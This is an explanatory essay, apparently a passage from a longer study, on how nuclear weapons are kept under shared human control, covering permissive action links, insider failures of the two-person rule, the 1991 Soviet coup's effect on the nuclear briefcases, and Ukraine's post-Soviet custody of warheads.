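During the Cuban missile crisis, four months after Kennedy's order, some PALs were in place, but the Jupiter missiles in Turkey had none. The American commander there had instructions to destroy the missiles if necessary to prevent a launch without Kennedy's permission. In March 1963 the government raised the programme's priority again, as recorded in the National Security Council's *Assignment of Highest National Priority to Project PAL* (1963).

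Even so, in 1974, when two NATO members fought each other, the secretary of defense learned that many American tactical weapons in the region still had no PALs and that some local commanders wanted to get hold of the weapons, according to the memoir of Thomas Reed, a former secretary of the Air Force. Holifield's group had described this danger fourteen years earlier. Reed did not name the countries, but they were presumably Greece and Turkey, which clashed over Cyprus that year.

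Deployment took another two years to complete, and even then it included much old equipment. In 1981 about half of the American nuclear weapons in Europe still had mechanical combination locks, which Wiesner had recommended for some weapons in 1962 as an interim measure. The United States offered the technology to the Soviet Union in 1971, but the Soviets declined, preferring to rely on people watching one another.

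### The dispute over eight zeros

The best-known story about nuclear locks comes from Bruce Blair, a Minuteman launch officer in the early 1970s and later a prominent critic of nuclear command. Blair (2004), in *Keeping Presidents in the Nuclear Dark*, described telling Robert McNamara, secretary of defense under Kennedy and Johnson, that the Air Force had installed the Minuteman locks McNamara insisted on, but "everyone knew the combination". Strategic Air Command, which ran the missiles, had set it to eight zeros so that the locks could not delay a wartime launch. The launch checklist required crews to confirm that every digit was still zero. McNamara replied that he was "shocked, absolutely shocked and outraged".

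The story spread widely in 2013, and the House Armed Services Committee asked the military whether it was true. According to Nextgov's *Pentagon Insists Nuclear Missile Launch Code Was Never '00000000'* (2014), the military replied that no code of eight zeros had ever been used to enable a Minuteman. According to the blog Commonplace Facts (2020), the military also said in its reply that a launch needs codes that are not stored in the launch centres.

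Blair (2015) responded by citing two Minuteman manuals and a Strategic Air Command history. In the manual that took effect in June 1973, the eight code switches on the enabling panel are normally at zero, and the launch checklist has no step for entering a code. The crew member turns a switch, which makes a "secure code" available to the rest of the equipment. In the March 1978 manual, the crew must insert an unlock code first. Between the two manuals, according to the command's own history for 1977, it removed the enabling code from the launch centres and fitted new panels that needed a code sent with the launch order.

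These documents show that Blair was right on the more important point, that before 1977 a crew needed no secret from outside to enable its missiles. They are less conclusive about the zeros. The manual gives the setting for normal conditions, and the claim that it stayed the same during a launch rests on Blair's memory and the missing checklist step. The code that enabled the missiles may have been a different number stored inside the equipment, and the zeros just the position of the dials. In that case the military's denial could be literally true, but Congress would still have got the wrong idea of how much protection the locks gave.

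The Minuteman panel controlled the launch of the missile, so it was not strictly a PAL, which is part of the warhead. The Department of Defense calls the modern version of the panel the Positive Enable System. Bellovin pointed out that Blair had confused the two kinds of lock, and Elliott noticed that eight digits fit none of the known PAL categories. A launch lock does not protect a warhead that thieves have removed from its missile, and setting it to zeros would not have weakened any lock inside the warhead. A crew also could not have started a war with the zeros alone, because, as HuffPost noted, the paired keys, the safes and the authenticated orders were still in place.

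Blair's two accounts give different reasons for the change in 1977. In the first he stressed an article he had published that year, with Garry Brewer, on the terrorist threat to nuclear programmes. In the second he said Strategic Air Command wanted to save money by using fewer crews. This meant more frequent shifts, so the command decided to let one officer sleep on duty and needed a safeguard to make up for having only one officer awake. In effect, a code replaced part of the two-person rule. The command's history supports this second explanation, though Blair's warnings may have helped.

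### Why navies held out

Every reason for putting PALs on weapons in Europe was weaker at sea. No allied pilot had access to a submarine's missiles, and an invading army was unlikely to capture them. The Joint Committee had pressed for the locks, but it objected to putting them on weapons aboard American ships, where it thought their only effect might be delay.

Submarines also had a communications problem. The extremely low frequency radio that reaches a deeply submerged boat carries about one bit a minute. A twelve-digit code contains about 40 bits, so sending it would take about 40 minutes, longer than a missile takes to fly between continents. Other radio bands are faster, but the calculation shows why a navy would not want its deterrent to depend on receiving a code. Britain's sealed letters to its submarine commanders, meant for use after the government has been destroyed, would be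 pointless if the boat needed a code from that government to fire.

The US Navy relied instead on procedures involving much of the crew, and activated PALs on some weapons, such as nuclear depth charges, only when they came ashore. According to Bellovin, it had added a use-control system to its submarine-based missiles by 1997. This did not mean putting a PAL in the warhead, and Elliott's 2005 survey lists the PAL status of the Trident warheads as unknown.

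### Whoever holds the code

A PAL shifts the power to use a weapon from whoever holds the weapon to whoever holds the code. In 1960, a German pilot only had to get past one sentry. With a lock in the bomb, he would also have needed a code, and the protection this added depended on who knew it. A rebel colonel could threaten the American custodian at the airfield for the code if the custodian knew it. If only a distant headquarters knew it, the colonel could not use the bomb, but neither could the custodian once the telephone lines were down.

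The person with the legal authority to use a weapon does not necessarily hold its code. The card that an American president carries identifies him to the military but does not unlock weapons. According to Air Force Global Strike Command, the National Security Agency and Strategic Command supply the codes that enable and launch a Minuteman III. People below the president must therefore make, store and send the codes, and they need their own two-person rule. A similar separation left Ukraine after 1991 with missiles on its soil that it could not readily use. Pakistan says it has code locks, which raises the same question of who keeps the codes.

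The protection also ends once a unit receives the code, because the unit then controls its weapons much as it would without a lock. War on the Rocks describes PALs as a safeguard mainly for transit and storage. Until the code is released, the protection depends on the right people holding it. A colonel who captured the headquarters and its codes could use the weapons, and if he could also change the codes, he could lock the lawful government out of its own arsenal.

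## How insiders have beaten or worn down shared control

Most recorded failures of shared control did not involve anyone breaking a lock. Sometimes the people responsible for the checks had stopped making them. In other cases, an insider did the damage in a job that needed no second person, or several insiders acted together, sometimes under threat. A rule that works well against one of these failures may do nothing about another.

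### Checks that people stopped making

On 29 August 2007, airmen at Minot Air Force Base in North Dakota loaded twelve cruise missiles onto a B-52 bomber bound for Barksdale, Louisiana, where the Air Force planned to retire them. They believed all twelve carried dummy warheads, but six carried nuclear ones. Several crews handled the missiles without checking them properly, and the bomber's navigator inspected only the six with dummy warheads. The aircraft stood overnight without the guard that nuclear weapons require, flew to Barksdale the next day, and stood for hours more before airmen there noticed the nuclear warheads. For about 36 hours, nobody in the Air Force knew that the six weapons had left storage.

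Nobody at Minot meant any harm, and the warheads' locks and safety devices made a nuclear explosion very unlikely. But the Air Force's two-person rule was in force at the base the whole time, and it didn't help because it applies to nuclear weapons and the airmen thought they were handling something else. Each crew also trusted the one before it, so the later checks, which looked independent on paper, added little to the first.

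In January 2014 the Air Force announced that launch officers at Malmstrom Air Force Base in Montana had shared answers to a monthly proficiency test, some by text message. Investigators had found the cheating during a drug inquiry. Within about two weeks the number of officers under suspicion rose from 34 to 92, nearly half of the base's launch officers. The 92 included some who had known about the cheating and kept quiet. The pass mark was 90%, but commanders used the scores in deciding promotions, and officers came to believe that they needed 100%.

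The cheating damaged one of the assumptions behind the two-person rule, that each officer knows the procedures well enough to catch the other's mistake and will report it. It did not enable anyone to launch a missile. Guards at Y-12, a nuclear weapons plant in Tennessee, had a similar incentive. Their employer earned $2.2 million in bonuses for performance in mock attacks, and an inspector general found in 2004 that managers had been telling the guards in advance which buildings the attackers would target. Bunn and Sagan (2014) use the Y-12 case in *A Worst Practices Guide to Insider Threats* to argue that a test is reliable only if it is independent of the people it measures.

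### Jobs that one person could do alone

John Walker, a US Navy communications specialist, sold secrets to the Soviet Union from about 1967 until his arrest in 1985. The most valuable were lists of cryptographic keys, the settings that the Navy's cipher machines used each day. Walker left the Navy in 1976, but he had already recruited a colleague, Jerry Whitworth, and he later brought in his brother and his son. Although the four men conspired, they did not need one another's help to reach the material, and Walker and Whitworth could each photograph key lists alone.

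After the arrests, the government began requiring two-person integrity for top-secret keys. Two authorized people must stay with the material, and its safe has two locks so that neither person can open it alone. Under this rule, Walker would have had to win over or distract a partner at every post, which would probably have shortened his career as a spy.

In *Insider Threats* (2017), a panel discussion published by the Stanford Center for International Security and Cooperation, Sagan mentioned Christopher Cooke, an Air Force officer who sold secret launch-code information to the Soviet Union. Cooke served on a missile crew, where the two-person rule prevented him from launching anything alone but did not stop him from disclosing what he knew.

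Edward Snowden was a system administrator for the National Security Agency (NSA), which collects electronic intelligence for the United States, and part of his job was to look for security weaknesses. In 2013 he gave journalists a very large number of the agency's secret files. According to *A Worst Practices Guide to Preventing Leaks, Attacks, Theft, and Sabotage* (Bunn and Sagan, 2018), the agency had not yet installed software to detect unusual activity at his site in Hawaii, and simple copying tools were enough. In June 2013 the agency's director, General Keith Alexander, told Congress that it was introducing a two-person rule for system administrators. In August he said he also planned to cut the number of administrators by about 90%, mostly by automating their work. In 2016 an audit by the Pentagon's inspector general found that the agency had still not effectively reduced the number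 of people with privileged access.

Both reforms came after the damage. A two-person rule protects only the acts that officials think to put under it. They had long considered launching a missile too dangerous to leave to one person, but they had not seen copying a key list or administering a server that way.

### Several insiders together

In June 1984 the Indian prime minister, Indira Gandhi, sent troops against Sikh separatists in the Golden Temple at Amritsar. Death threats followed, and her security service posted more guards at her residence. Officials suggested moving Sikh guards to the outer perimeter, but Gandhi refused because she thought singling out one community would discredit her claim to be secular. On 31 October two of her Sikh guards shot her dead: Beant Singh, a long-serving favourite, and Satwant Singh, who had recently joined. According to Sagan, they had conspired to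 serve on the same detail.

No rule required two guards to agree before one fired, and either man was close enough to kill her by himself. A second guard could protect her only by intervening, and the conspiracy removed that protection. The officer in charge of her security later said that the service had reorganized to stop an attack from outside.

The 2004 Northern Bank robbery in Belfast is a clearer case of thieves beating a two-person rule. Opening the vault required two managers, so the thieves took the families of two bank employees hostage and forced both men to help. They stole about £26 million. Prosecutors later charged one of the employees, Chris Ward, with taking part willingly, but the court cleared him. At the trial the other, Kevin McMullan, said that thieves did not need dynamite: "You just need to take someone's wife away from them." Both keyholders were honest, so background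 checks could not have helped. If a gang that can coerce one keyholder has an 80% chance of also coercing the second (an illustrative figure), the second key lowers the risk of a coerced opening by only a fifth. Thieves in digital finance have obtained enough signatures to meet a threshold without threats, by deceiving honest signers about what they were approving.

*The Perfect Heist* (Lafleur, Purvis and colleagues, 2015) offers the most useful count of how often insiders act together. The study, done for Sandia, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, examined 23 high-value heists and attempts and identified 27 insiders. Heists with several insiders outnumbered those with one. Bunn and Sagan cite this in their 2018 slides as evidence that conspiracies are not unusual, but 11 of the 27 insiders were coerced, and only one of the 23 heists had more than one willing insider. In that heist,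 a robbery of a London safe-deposit centre, the owner worked with a customer.

An older RAND study, cited by Bunn and Sagan, put insider conspiracies at about 10% of the crimes it covered and attributed 41% of insider thefts at guarded non-nuclear sites to the guards. These figures are hard to compare with Sandia's, partly because Lafleur and colleagues count customers and people under duress as insiders. Sandia's 23 cases were also famous, well-planned crimes, so they don't show how often ordinary keyholders collude. Still, the cases suggest that a designer should worry at least as much about one gang coercing two honest keyholders as about two keyholders deciding to steal.

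One practical defence is to give keyholders a way to signal duress. A robbery of a Chase Manhattan bank failed because one manager telephoned a disguised warning to another, who called the police. Such a signal protects the vault without open resistance, though it may still put hostages at risk.

### Ten lessons from past mistakes

Bunn and Sagan wrote their guide because nuclear organisations share their good practices more readily than their failures. It draws on banks, bodyguards and intelligence agencies as well as nuclear sites.

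| Lesson, in brief | One of the cases behind it |
|---|---|
| Serious insider problems can happen in any organisation | Gandhi's trusted bodyguards |
| Background checks do not solve the problem | Leonid Smirnov, a trusted employee of many years, stole 1.5 kg of highly enriched uranium in Russia in 1992 |
| People may ignore even severe warning signs | An Army psychiatrist, Nidal Hasan, voiced violent views for years before killing 13 people at Fort Hood in 2009 |
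| Insiders do conspire | A group at a Russian weapons facility tried to steal 18.5 kg of highly enriched uranium in 1998 |
| No single measure is enough | Researchers secretly defeated all 120 types of tamper seal they tested, in about five minutes each on average |
| Culture and disgruntlement matter | In one study, 92% of computer sabotage cases followed a setback at work, such as a demotion |
| Insiders can work around security they know | Robert Hanssen, a Russian spy in the FBI, searched its database for his own name |
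| People do not always follow security rules | Y-12 managers leaked the plans for mock attacks |
| Insiders can do harm without meaning to | The scientist believed to have posted anthrax in 2001 probably wanted attention for the threat, but five people died |
| Plan to limit damage as well as prevent it | A Japanese prefecture replaced a nuclear accident drill with a drill for heavy snow the year before Fukushima |

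In a study of computer sabotage, 97% of the insiders had caused concern among colleagues or supervisors beforehand. That figure does not show how many harmless employees cause the same concern. Suppose that one employee in 1,000 will turn saboteur, and that 97% of saboteurs and 10% of everyone else show warning signs. Only about 1% of the people showing signs would then be saboteurs. Managers who ignore such signs are therefore right most of the time, which makes the habit hard to break.

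Workers who report a colleague can also get into trouble with their bosses. Bunn told the Stanford panel about a worker at Y-12 who reported that a colleague with a rare skill in uranium processing had begun to act strangely. The plant took the colleague off the work for a couple of weeks, and the boss complained to the worker about the delay. Bunn expected that the worker would never report anyone again. A two-person rule relies on partners to make this kind of report, often about a friend.

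Bunn and Sagan drew their lessons from cases they chose because something had gone wrong. This is a good way to find weaknesses, but it cannot measure how much each remedy helps, because the guide does not compare the organisations that failed with similar ones that did not. Bunn and Sagan call for more empirical research.

### When more guards bring less security

Gandhi's murder is a good example of Sagan's warning about extra guards, because the guard recently added to her protection became one of her killers. Sagan's *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* describes two ways besides common-cause failure that more guards can backfire. People may do less because they expect someone else to do it (social shirking), and an organisation may take greater risks because it feels safer (overcompensation).

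The Hasan case includes an example of shirking. Two FBI-led task forces knew of Hasan's emails to a terrorist leader, but each believed the other was following the correspondence, so neither did, and sixteen further messages went unread. Carroll (2004), in *Redundancy as a Design Principle and an Operating Principle*, describes two pilots who had to confirm independently what kind of helicopters they had seen. The second had no clear view and reported only that he saw two helicopters, and each pilot assumed the other had identified them correctly.

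The effect can cancel the benefit of a second check. Suppose a person working alone catches 90% of improper orders. Two equally careful people who check independently would miss only 1%. If each relaxes and catches 70%, together they miss 9%, barely better than the 10% missed by one careful person. If each catches 60%, they miss 16%, and the institution would be safer with one careful person working alone.

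Overcompensation is harder to establish. Using permissive action links to place more weapons near the front line is a plausible example. Ghaffarzadegan (2008), in *How a System Backfires*, simulated a simple security system as its guard force grew. Common-cause errors made the system backfire and shirking made their effect worse, but overcompensation did not cause backfiring. Such a simulation only tests whether the argument is internally consistent, since its results depend on its assumptions.

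Sagan's warning about common causes applies most directly where each new person can do harm alone, as an armed bodyguard can. It applies less where several people must agree and the threshold rises with their number. If each keyholder independently has the same illustrative 5% chance of being corrupt as before, adding a sixth to a 2-of-5 arrangement raises the risk of capture from 2.3% to 3.3%. If the institution also raises the threshold to three, the risk falls to 0.22%.

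Shirking is less of a danger when each person has a separate task and must record a result before seeing anyone else's. An institution avoids overcompensation if it keeps its other precautions and does not use the added safety to justify new risks. The Minot incident showed that these conditions are harder to maintain than to write into a procedure.

### Screening the people who hold the keys

The US Personnel Reliability Program governs who may work with nuclear weapons. A commander certifies each person after a review of their background, health and conduct. Supervisors, medical staff and colleagues must then report anything that raises doubts, and the commander can suspend the person or remove them permanently.

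Department of Defense figures show about 66,000 permanent removals from 1975 to 1990, an average of roughly 4,100 a year. The rate fell from about 4.3% of certified personnel in 1975 to about 3% in 1990. The reasons included drug and alcohol abuse, psychiatric problems and misconduct.

These figures show that the programme removed thousands of people whom the military judged unreliable after they had been given access to nuclear weapons or related duties. They don't show how many would have misused a weapon, which was surely a tiny fraction, or how many unsuitable people stayed. If a programme removes 4% of its workforce and this is 80% of those who are unsuitable, another 1% remains. If it is only half of them, another 4% remains. A falling removal rate could reflect either better recruits or laxer supervision.

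*NC3 Insider Threats* (Schouten, 2019) recounts a 1991 study by Herbert Abrams that described four cases within a single year at the Bangor submarine base in Washington State, which held about 1,700 nuclear weapons. Certified service members, of whom the base had just over 1,000 at the time, committed two murders, a murder-suicide and a suicide. None of the cases was an attempt to misuse a nuclear weapon, but each was a serious breakdown that the certification programme had failed to detect.

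Schouten argues that initial screening has limited long-term value if most insiders turn against their organisation after joining it, and he favours repeated checks and a workplace where colleagues speak up. Among known American spies, the share who spied only for money fell from 74% in the 1980s to 7% between 1990 and 2007, when divided loyalties became the most common motive. A screening programme that looks mainly for debts would have missed many of the later spies. Screening can also fail when the insider is senior, because subordinates are poorly placed to report a powerful superior such as A. Q. Khan, who sold Pakistan's nuclear technology abroad.

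### Failures and successes that leave no record

Secrecy hides some failures. Bunn and Sagan think they have probably missed some serious nuclear cases, and Sagan said that few staff at the Livermore weapons laboratory knew the history of insider cases there. Even conspicuous sabotage may go unsolved. In August 2014 someone drained the lubricant from a turbine at the Doel-4 nuclear plant in Belgium, causing about $200 million in damage, and investigators could not identify the culprit.

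Successes are even harder to count, since an insider who gives up a plan because it would need a partner leaves no trace. A list of known cases will therefore make shared control look worse than it is. Lafleur studied robberies because nuclear cases are scarce, as he explained in Sandia National Laboratories' *Sandia report draws lessons learned from ‘perfect heists’ for national security*.

No unauthorized nuclear detonation is known to have occurred in about 80 years. This is the most important fact in favour of the present arrangements, but it doesn't show how much credit the two-person rule deserves, because there was no such detonation before the rule existed either. It is also compatible with a substantial risk. If the chance had been the same every year, 80 years without a detonation would rule out, at the usual 95% confidence level, only an annual risk above about 3.7%. At that rate,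 at least one detonation within a century would be almost certain. The true risk is probably much lower, judging by how the existing locks and procedures work, but 80 years without a detonation is too short a record to establish that.

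## Soviet nuclear custody in the August 1991 coup and the breakup

In August 1991 a group of Soviet officials tried to overthrow President Mikhail Gorbachev, and four months later the Soviet Union, which had roughly 30,000 nuclear weapons, ceased to exist. A superior can overrule a dishonest guard or a careless crew, but in these months the confusion was in the national leadership. For three days it was unclear who led the state, and by the end of the year the weapons were in four countries.

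### Three briefcases and the network behind them

Soviet leaders could authorize a nuclear strike through the Cheget, a terminal built into a briefcase. A retired colonel, whose account is summarized on the blog Russian Defense Policy, traces the device to the 1970s, when the leadership feared a surprise attack by American missiles with short flight times. It entered service in 1983. By 1991 the president, the defence minister and the chief of the General Staff, the armed forces' central command, each had one. Tsypkin (2004), in *Adventures of the "Nuclear Briefcase"*, describes the networks that connected the briefcases. Kavkaz let senior officials confer while they made a decision, and it fed into Kazbek, which linked everyone involved in commanding the strategic forces.

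The Cheget briefcase could not launch a missile by itself. The Moscow Times' *Whose Nuclear Button?* distinguishes the authorizing codes that the briefcase sent to the General Staff from the enabling codes, held by the military, that a missile needed to launch. The Soviet Union also had its own electronic locks on warheads by this time.

Nikolai Sokov's chapter in *Nuclear Weapons Security Crises* (Sokolski and Tertrais, 2013) gives the fullest description of how the three terminals worked together. The president's terminal had priority. He could use it to raise the level of alert and, once the early warning system registered an attack, to send the codes that unblocked the launch command. The holders of the other two could normally only confer and advise, but they could authorize a launch if a preliminary order was already in force and the president's terminal had been out of contact for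 an extended period. This guarded against lockout if the first missiles killed the president.

Experts disagree about how many of the three holders must agree to a launch. Bruno Tertrais, in the same book, notes claims that Russia, which inherited the system, needs the agreement of all three and a force commander, though most informed sources say that any one of the three can launch a strike. With the illustrative 5% chances of corruption and absence used earlier, a rule that accepts any one holder has a 14.3% risk of capture and almost no risk of lockout, while a rule that needs all three has almost no risk of capture and a 14.3% risk of lockout. In August 1991 the plotters included one of the three holders and had cut off another.

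### Foros and Moscow, 18 and 19 August

Gorbachev was on holiday at Foros in Crimea, two days before the planned signing of a treaty that would give the Soviet republics more autonomy. Nine officers had travelled with his nuclear command terminal. Three at a time worked 24-hour watches in a guesthouse about 100 metres from his house, and the other six stayed at a military holiday centre with no radio or television. The watch took orders only from the president. But the KGB, the Soviet security service, guarded the estate and ran its communications, and the KGB's chairman was one of the plotters.

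Tsypkin translated the officers' testimony from a book by the prosecutors in the case. At 16:32 on 18 August the watch lost its communication lines and its television went blank. One radio telephone still reached a nearby government exchange, which reported only "a breakdown". At about 16:40 a KGB general took the watch commander, Lieutenant Colonel Vladimir Kirillov, to see General Valentin Varennikov, head of the ground forces and another of the plotters. Varennikov told him that the communications centre should be off and would stay off for 24 hours, and that the president knew. After 17:00 the exchange stopped answering. Kirillov asked the head of the president's KGB bodyguards what was happening and was told that it was none of his business.

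In Moscow, Colonel Viktor Boldyrev commanded the General Staff unit that handled the president's terminal. He learned after 17:00 that the connection had been lost, asked someone to look into it and, according to The Moscow Times, went home as usual. At 07:45 the next morning, a duty officer told him that a rock slide near Foros had damaged the cable. Boldyrev had already heard on the radio that an Emergency Committee had taken power.

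At 08:30 Boldyrev's superior ordered him to bring the terminal and its officers back to Moscow. Boldyrev could not reach the officers until a deputy chairman of the KGB gave permission, after which the telephones worked again. Meanwhile, the group's senior officer had arrived at the estate. A border guard colonel turned him away but gave him a transistor radio, from which he learned of the coup. The watch left the estate by 14:00, and that evening all nine officers flew to Moscow with the terminal, whose memory had been erased. Gorbachev regained control of his nuclear briefcase only after the coup failed, about three days after he lost it.

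The three officers on watch could observe one another, but this gave no protection because one organisation, the KGB, controlled their telephones, their door and the news they received. The plotters therefore did not have to corrupt any of the officers. Tsypkin considers the weakness political rather than technical, since the officers and their superiors accepted the KGB's interference out of a decades-old habit of fear.

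### Could the plotters have launched?

Two officials gave seemingly opposite accounts of whether the strategic forces could operate without the president. Boldyrev testified that the whole strategic command system was disabled without the president's terminal. Yuri Maslyukov, who headed the commission overseeing Soviet military industry, said that the General Staff could launch a retaliatory strike without the president's authorization. The prosecutor Valentin Stepankov agreed with Maslyukov and concluded that the top generals and the KGB controlled the nuclear forces.

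Boldyrev and Maslyukov may both have been right. Boldyrev managed the electronic system and was probably describing its normal procedure, while Maslyukov was describing retaliation. A fallback for retaliating after the president's death would not necessarily have worked for a first strike.

What the other two terminals could do is harder to establish. Tsypkin, citing the command specialist Valery Yarynich, writes that operators in Moscow deactivated both once the president's had vanished. General Mikhail Moiseyev, the chief of the General Staff, told an Italian newspaper that he had changed the codes and made all three briefcases useless. He had reason to stress his caution because his own role was disputed. The Los Angeles Times, in *Several Experts Say Coup Raised Scary Questions on Nuclear Controls* (1991), named him as a supporter of the coup, but published a correction the next day saying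 this had not been established.

Sokov argues instead that when the president's terminal dropped off the network, the other two gained full powers, and that either Moiseyev or the defence minister, Dmitri Yazov, used his terminal to raise the nuclear alert on the morning of 19 August. His main evidence for the alert is two recollections published twenty years later. A submarine commander said that the Northern Fleet's missile submarines, even those in port, were on alert that day. In a blog post, a navigator from an air base near Khabarovsk recalled that ground staff loaded nuclear weapons onto the aircraft and that crews received envelopes containing arming codes. Commanders relaxed the alert about an hour later.

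*The Power of the NPT* (Budjeryn 2016), a study of how three Soviet successor states gave up nuclear weapons, cites a report that the commander of the rocket forces, General Yuri Maksimov, lowered the readiness of the land-based missiles. This is compatible with the account of a raised alert, because the two concern different services. But the alert does not prove that the terminals worked, since commanders could have raised it with an ordinary military order. Sokov also writes that the two lesser terminals could authorize a launch only after a preliminary order, and he does not show that one was in force when Gorbachev lost contact.

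### What the commanders chose to do

The commanders of the rocket forces, the navy and the air force doubted that the coup would succeed. Tsypkin reports, from "well-informed sources", that the three agreed to stop the plotters from issuing commands to the strategic nuclear forces. There is less evidence for this agreement than for the opposition of the air force commander, Yevgeny Shaposhnikov, which is well established. He wrote about it in his memoirs, and Sokov, who was in touch with an officer on the air force staff throughout the coup, confirms it.

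Such an agreement might not have been enough. Varennikov's ground forces had their own nuclear weapons, and Sokov found no sign that the directorate guarding the warheads resisted orders from the defence minister. If the Khabarovsk story is true, Shaposhnikov could not stop an order that armed his own aircraft. Bruce Blair told the Los Angeles Times that the Soviet system let the top leaders bypass the chain of command and fire some missiles by remote control.

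There is no evidence that anyone tried to launch, so the agreement went untested. Kramer (1991), in *Warheads and Soviet Chaos*, argued that removing Gorbachev's codes made any launch harder, including legitimate retaliation. If he was right, the coup came closer to preventing legitimate use of the weapons than to giving the plotters control of them. Gorbachev told the American senator Sam Nunn in September that he had "absolutely" kept control, according to a Soviet record published by the National Security Archive (2021). Nunn was not reassured, and the claim is hard to reconcile with the terminal having been disconnected or erased during the coup.

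The technical barriers probably made it very difficult for one faction to launch on its own, but the officers still had to decide whom to treat as president. Soviet succession rules provided a backup Cheget for the vice-president, Gennady Yanaev, if the president died or left office. The plotters had announced that Gorbachev was too ill to continue, so Yanaev had at least a claim to the backup, but only the military could activate it.

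There is no evidence that the officers gave Yanaev the terminal. Parliament had not confirmed him, his hands shook at his press conference, and Boris Yeltsin, the elected president of the Russian republic, was openly resisting the coup. An officer who gave Yanaev the terminal risked punishment if either Gorbachev or Yeltsin won. Yanaev's exclusion therefore depended more on the officers' choice than on the equipment, and they might have given the terminal to more convincing plotters.

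The government responded by moving the president's bodyguards and communications from the KGB to separate services, so that no single official could isolate him again. But by 2004 both were back under one agency, the Federal Protection Service. It answers directly to the president, but whoever controls it could again control his guards and telephones. Tsypkin knew of no change to the nuclear command system itself.

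### Weapons in four countries

The withdrawal of tactical (shorter-range, battlefield) nuclear weapons had begun before the coup. In January 1990, during violence in Baku, Azerbaijan, a crowd reportedly blocked a runway to stop bombers from flying nuclear weapons out, and the lead crew fired the aircraft's cannon into the concrete until the crowd scattered. Sokov heard this from a participant, and a second source confirmed the outline, but other reports of attacks on nuclear depots there remain uncertain.

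Sokov believes that by spring 1991 tactical weapons remained only in Russia, Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan. The National Security Archive argues that without the arms cuts Presidents Bush and Gorbachev announced that autumn, hundreds or even thousands of warheads would have remained in more than a dozen republics. The two accounts differ on how much was left to remove, but a great many weapons were still outside Russia when the Soviet Union broke up, according to Budjeryn's figures.

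| Republic | Warheads on long-range missiles | Warheads for bombers | Total strategic | Tactical |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ukraine | 1,240 | 588 | 1,828 | 2,633 |
| Kazakhstan | 1,040 | 370 | 1,410 | None |
| Belarus | 54 | None | 54 | More than 1,000 |

At a meeting on 5 September 1991, National Security Adviser Brent Scowcroft saw a benefit in dividing control of the strategic weapons among several republics, because it might reduce the size of any attack on the United States. Secretary of State James Baker feared a nuclear version of the war in Yugoslavia. Baker's view prevailed, and Washington made diplomatic recognition of the new states depend on a satisfactory answer about who would command the weapons.

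In December the republics' leaders agreed to keep a "joint command" of the forces and "single control" of the nuclear weapons within a loose new association, the Commonwealth of Independent States. Gorbachev's Cheget passed to Yeltsin. He was supposed to consult the leaders of Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan over a special conference telephone before any nuclear use, but they had no means of stopping him. According to the Belarusian leader, the four leaders used the telephone only once, to test it.

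Shaposhnikov, now commander of the joint forces, and his chief of staff inherited the other two terminals. They formally reported to all the heads of state, which Sokov says meant they effectively reported to no one. If Yeltsin's terminal had failed, the two officers might have gained full control of the arsenal. By March 1992, Russia had transferred the terminals to officials who answered only to Yeltsin.

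### Ukraine: possession without the codes

After 1991, command of the troops in Ukraine, custody of the warheads and the power to launch them no longer belonged to a single authority. Ukraine's parliament had declared in 1990 that the country would become non-nuclear, but in October 1991 it claimed a right to prevent the use of weapons from its territory. Ukrainian officials later talked of installing equipment to block Yeltsin's launch orders. For the weapons in Ukraine, this would have replaced one president's decision with something closer to a 2-of-2 scheme, in which a launch needed both Yeltsin's order and Ukraine's consent.

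On 5 April 1992 President Leonid Kravchuk put all strategic forces in Ukraine under the administrative command of his defence ministry. About half the officers of one heavy bomber division had already sworn allegiance to Ukraine, and by the end of April the officers of the other strategic units had done the same. The staff of two warhead storage units at air bases followed in May, and the rest by 1993. Ukraine then had physical control of the warheads as well as the missiles and bombers, but not the codes to arm them. Before the storage staff swore allegiance to Ukraine, the directorate in Moscow had reportedly ordered the removal of targeting data from the cruise missiles' warheads.

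Experts disagree about how long the codes could have kept Ukraine from taking operational control of the weapons. Russian rocket force experts estimated nine months, while Western analysts cited in Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine's nukeless fate* (2023) estimated 12 to 18. Both estimates are plausible for a country that built missiles and their guidance systems, but neither was tested. Some experts also thought Moscow could remotely disable missiles to prevent an unauthorized launch. Ukraine had the weapons in its own bases and was far more capable than the thief that designers of warhead locks usually have in mind.

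A Ukrainian military study in late 1991 had also concluded that the country could probably take control of the weapons, but it advised against trying. The long-range missiles could not hit targets closer than the Urals, so they could not threaten Moscow, and retargeting them would have required taking over the whole command system. Ukraine had no warhead factory and no uranium enrichment plant, so it would have struggled to maintain an arsenal even after breaking the locks. The codes would have delayed Ukraine's use of the weapons, but cost, the missiles' limited usefulness and foreign pressure gave it reasons not to try to break them.

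### The last transfers

Kravchuk halted the transfer of tactical weapons to Russia in February 1992, complaining that Ukraine could not verify their destruction. The two governments then agreed that representatives of both sides would check each warhead's serial number against Moscow's records, and the transfer finished in May. Elsewhere the withdrawals were hasty and the bookkeeping was often poor.

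In 1997 the Russian general Alexander Lebed said that dozens of portable nuclear devices were missing. The head of the commission he had set up announced in 2004 that it had matched the records to the weapons, and no credible evidence of a loss has emerged. Because Ukraine and Russia distrusted each other, they set up a stricter two-party check than Russia had with the other republics, where the arrangements rested on goodwill.

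The strategic warheads took longer to move to Russia. In May 1992 Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan signed the Lisbon Protocol, which committed them to join the Non-Proliferation Treaty as states without nuclear weapons. Ukraine's parliament resisted. Budjeryn found that many Ukrainian politicians saw the weapons less as a deterrent than as property their country had a right to as an equal heir of the Soviet Union. The Non-Proliferation Treaty had no category for such a claim, because it classed every state as either a nuclear power or not. All three countries had joined by 1994, and the last warheads were in Russia by 1996.

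Sokov attributes much of this outcome to the dominance of the United States, which could offer the new states money and recognition and had no serious rival for influence over them. He doubts that conditions would be as favourable if another nuclear state broke up.

### Locks and lawful authority

A code can show that an order came from the right terminal, but not that the person using it is still president or that his country still exists. The Soviet system was designed on the assumption that both would be true. During the coup, officers faced two rivals for the same office, and waiting a few days was enough to see who held it. After the breakup, officers in Ukraine had to choose between states, and a unit could change the ownership of its weapons by swearing a new oath.

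Sokov considers the motivation of military personnel the strongest defence against losing control of nuclear weapons in a political upheaval. He sees the disappearance of the state they swore to serve as the greatest danger to that motivation. Stronger locks would not remove this danger, because somebody must still decide who receives the codes. If custody is to outlast a government, there must be a rule for recognizing the lawful successor, and the keyholders must accept it before the old government is gone.

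## Pakistan's nuclear custody and the A.Q. Khan network

In Pakistan's worst known failure of nuclear custody, Abdul Qadeer Khan supplied Iran, North Korea and Libya with equipment and designs for making bomb fuel, though no weapons, between 1987 and 2003. He ran the country's main uranium enrichment laboratory for most of that time. The controls that Pakistan has since described publicly mostly concern its warheads, and a new constitutional amendment has changed who commands them.

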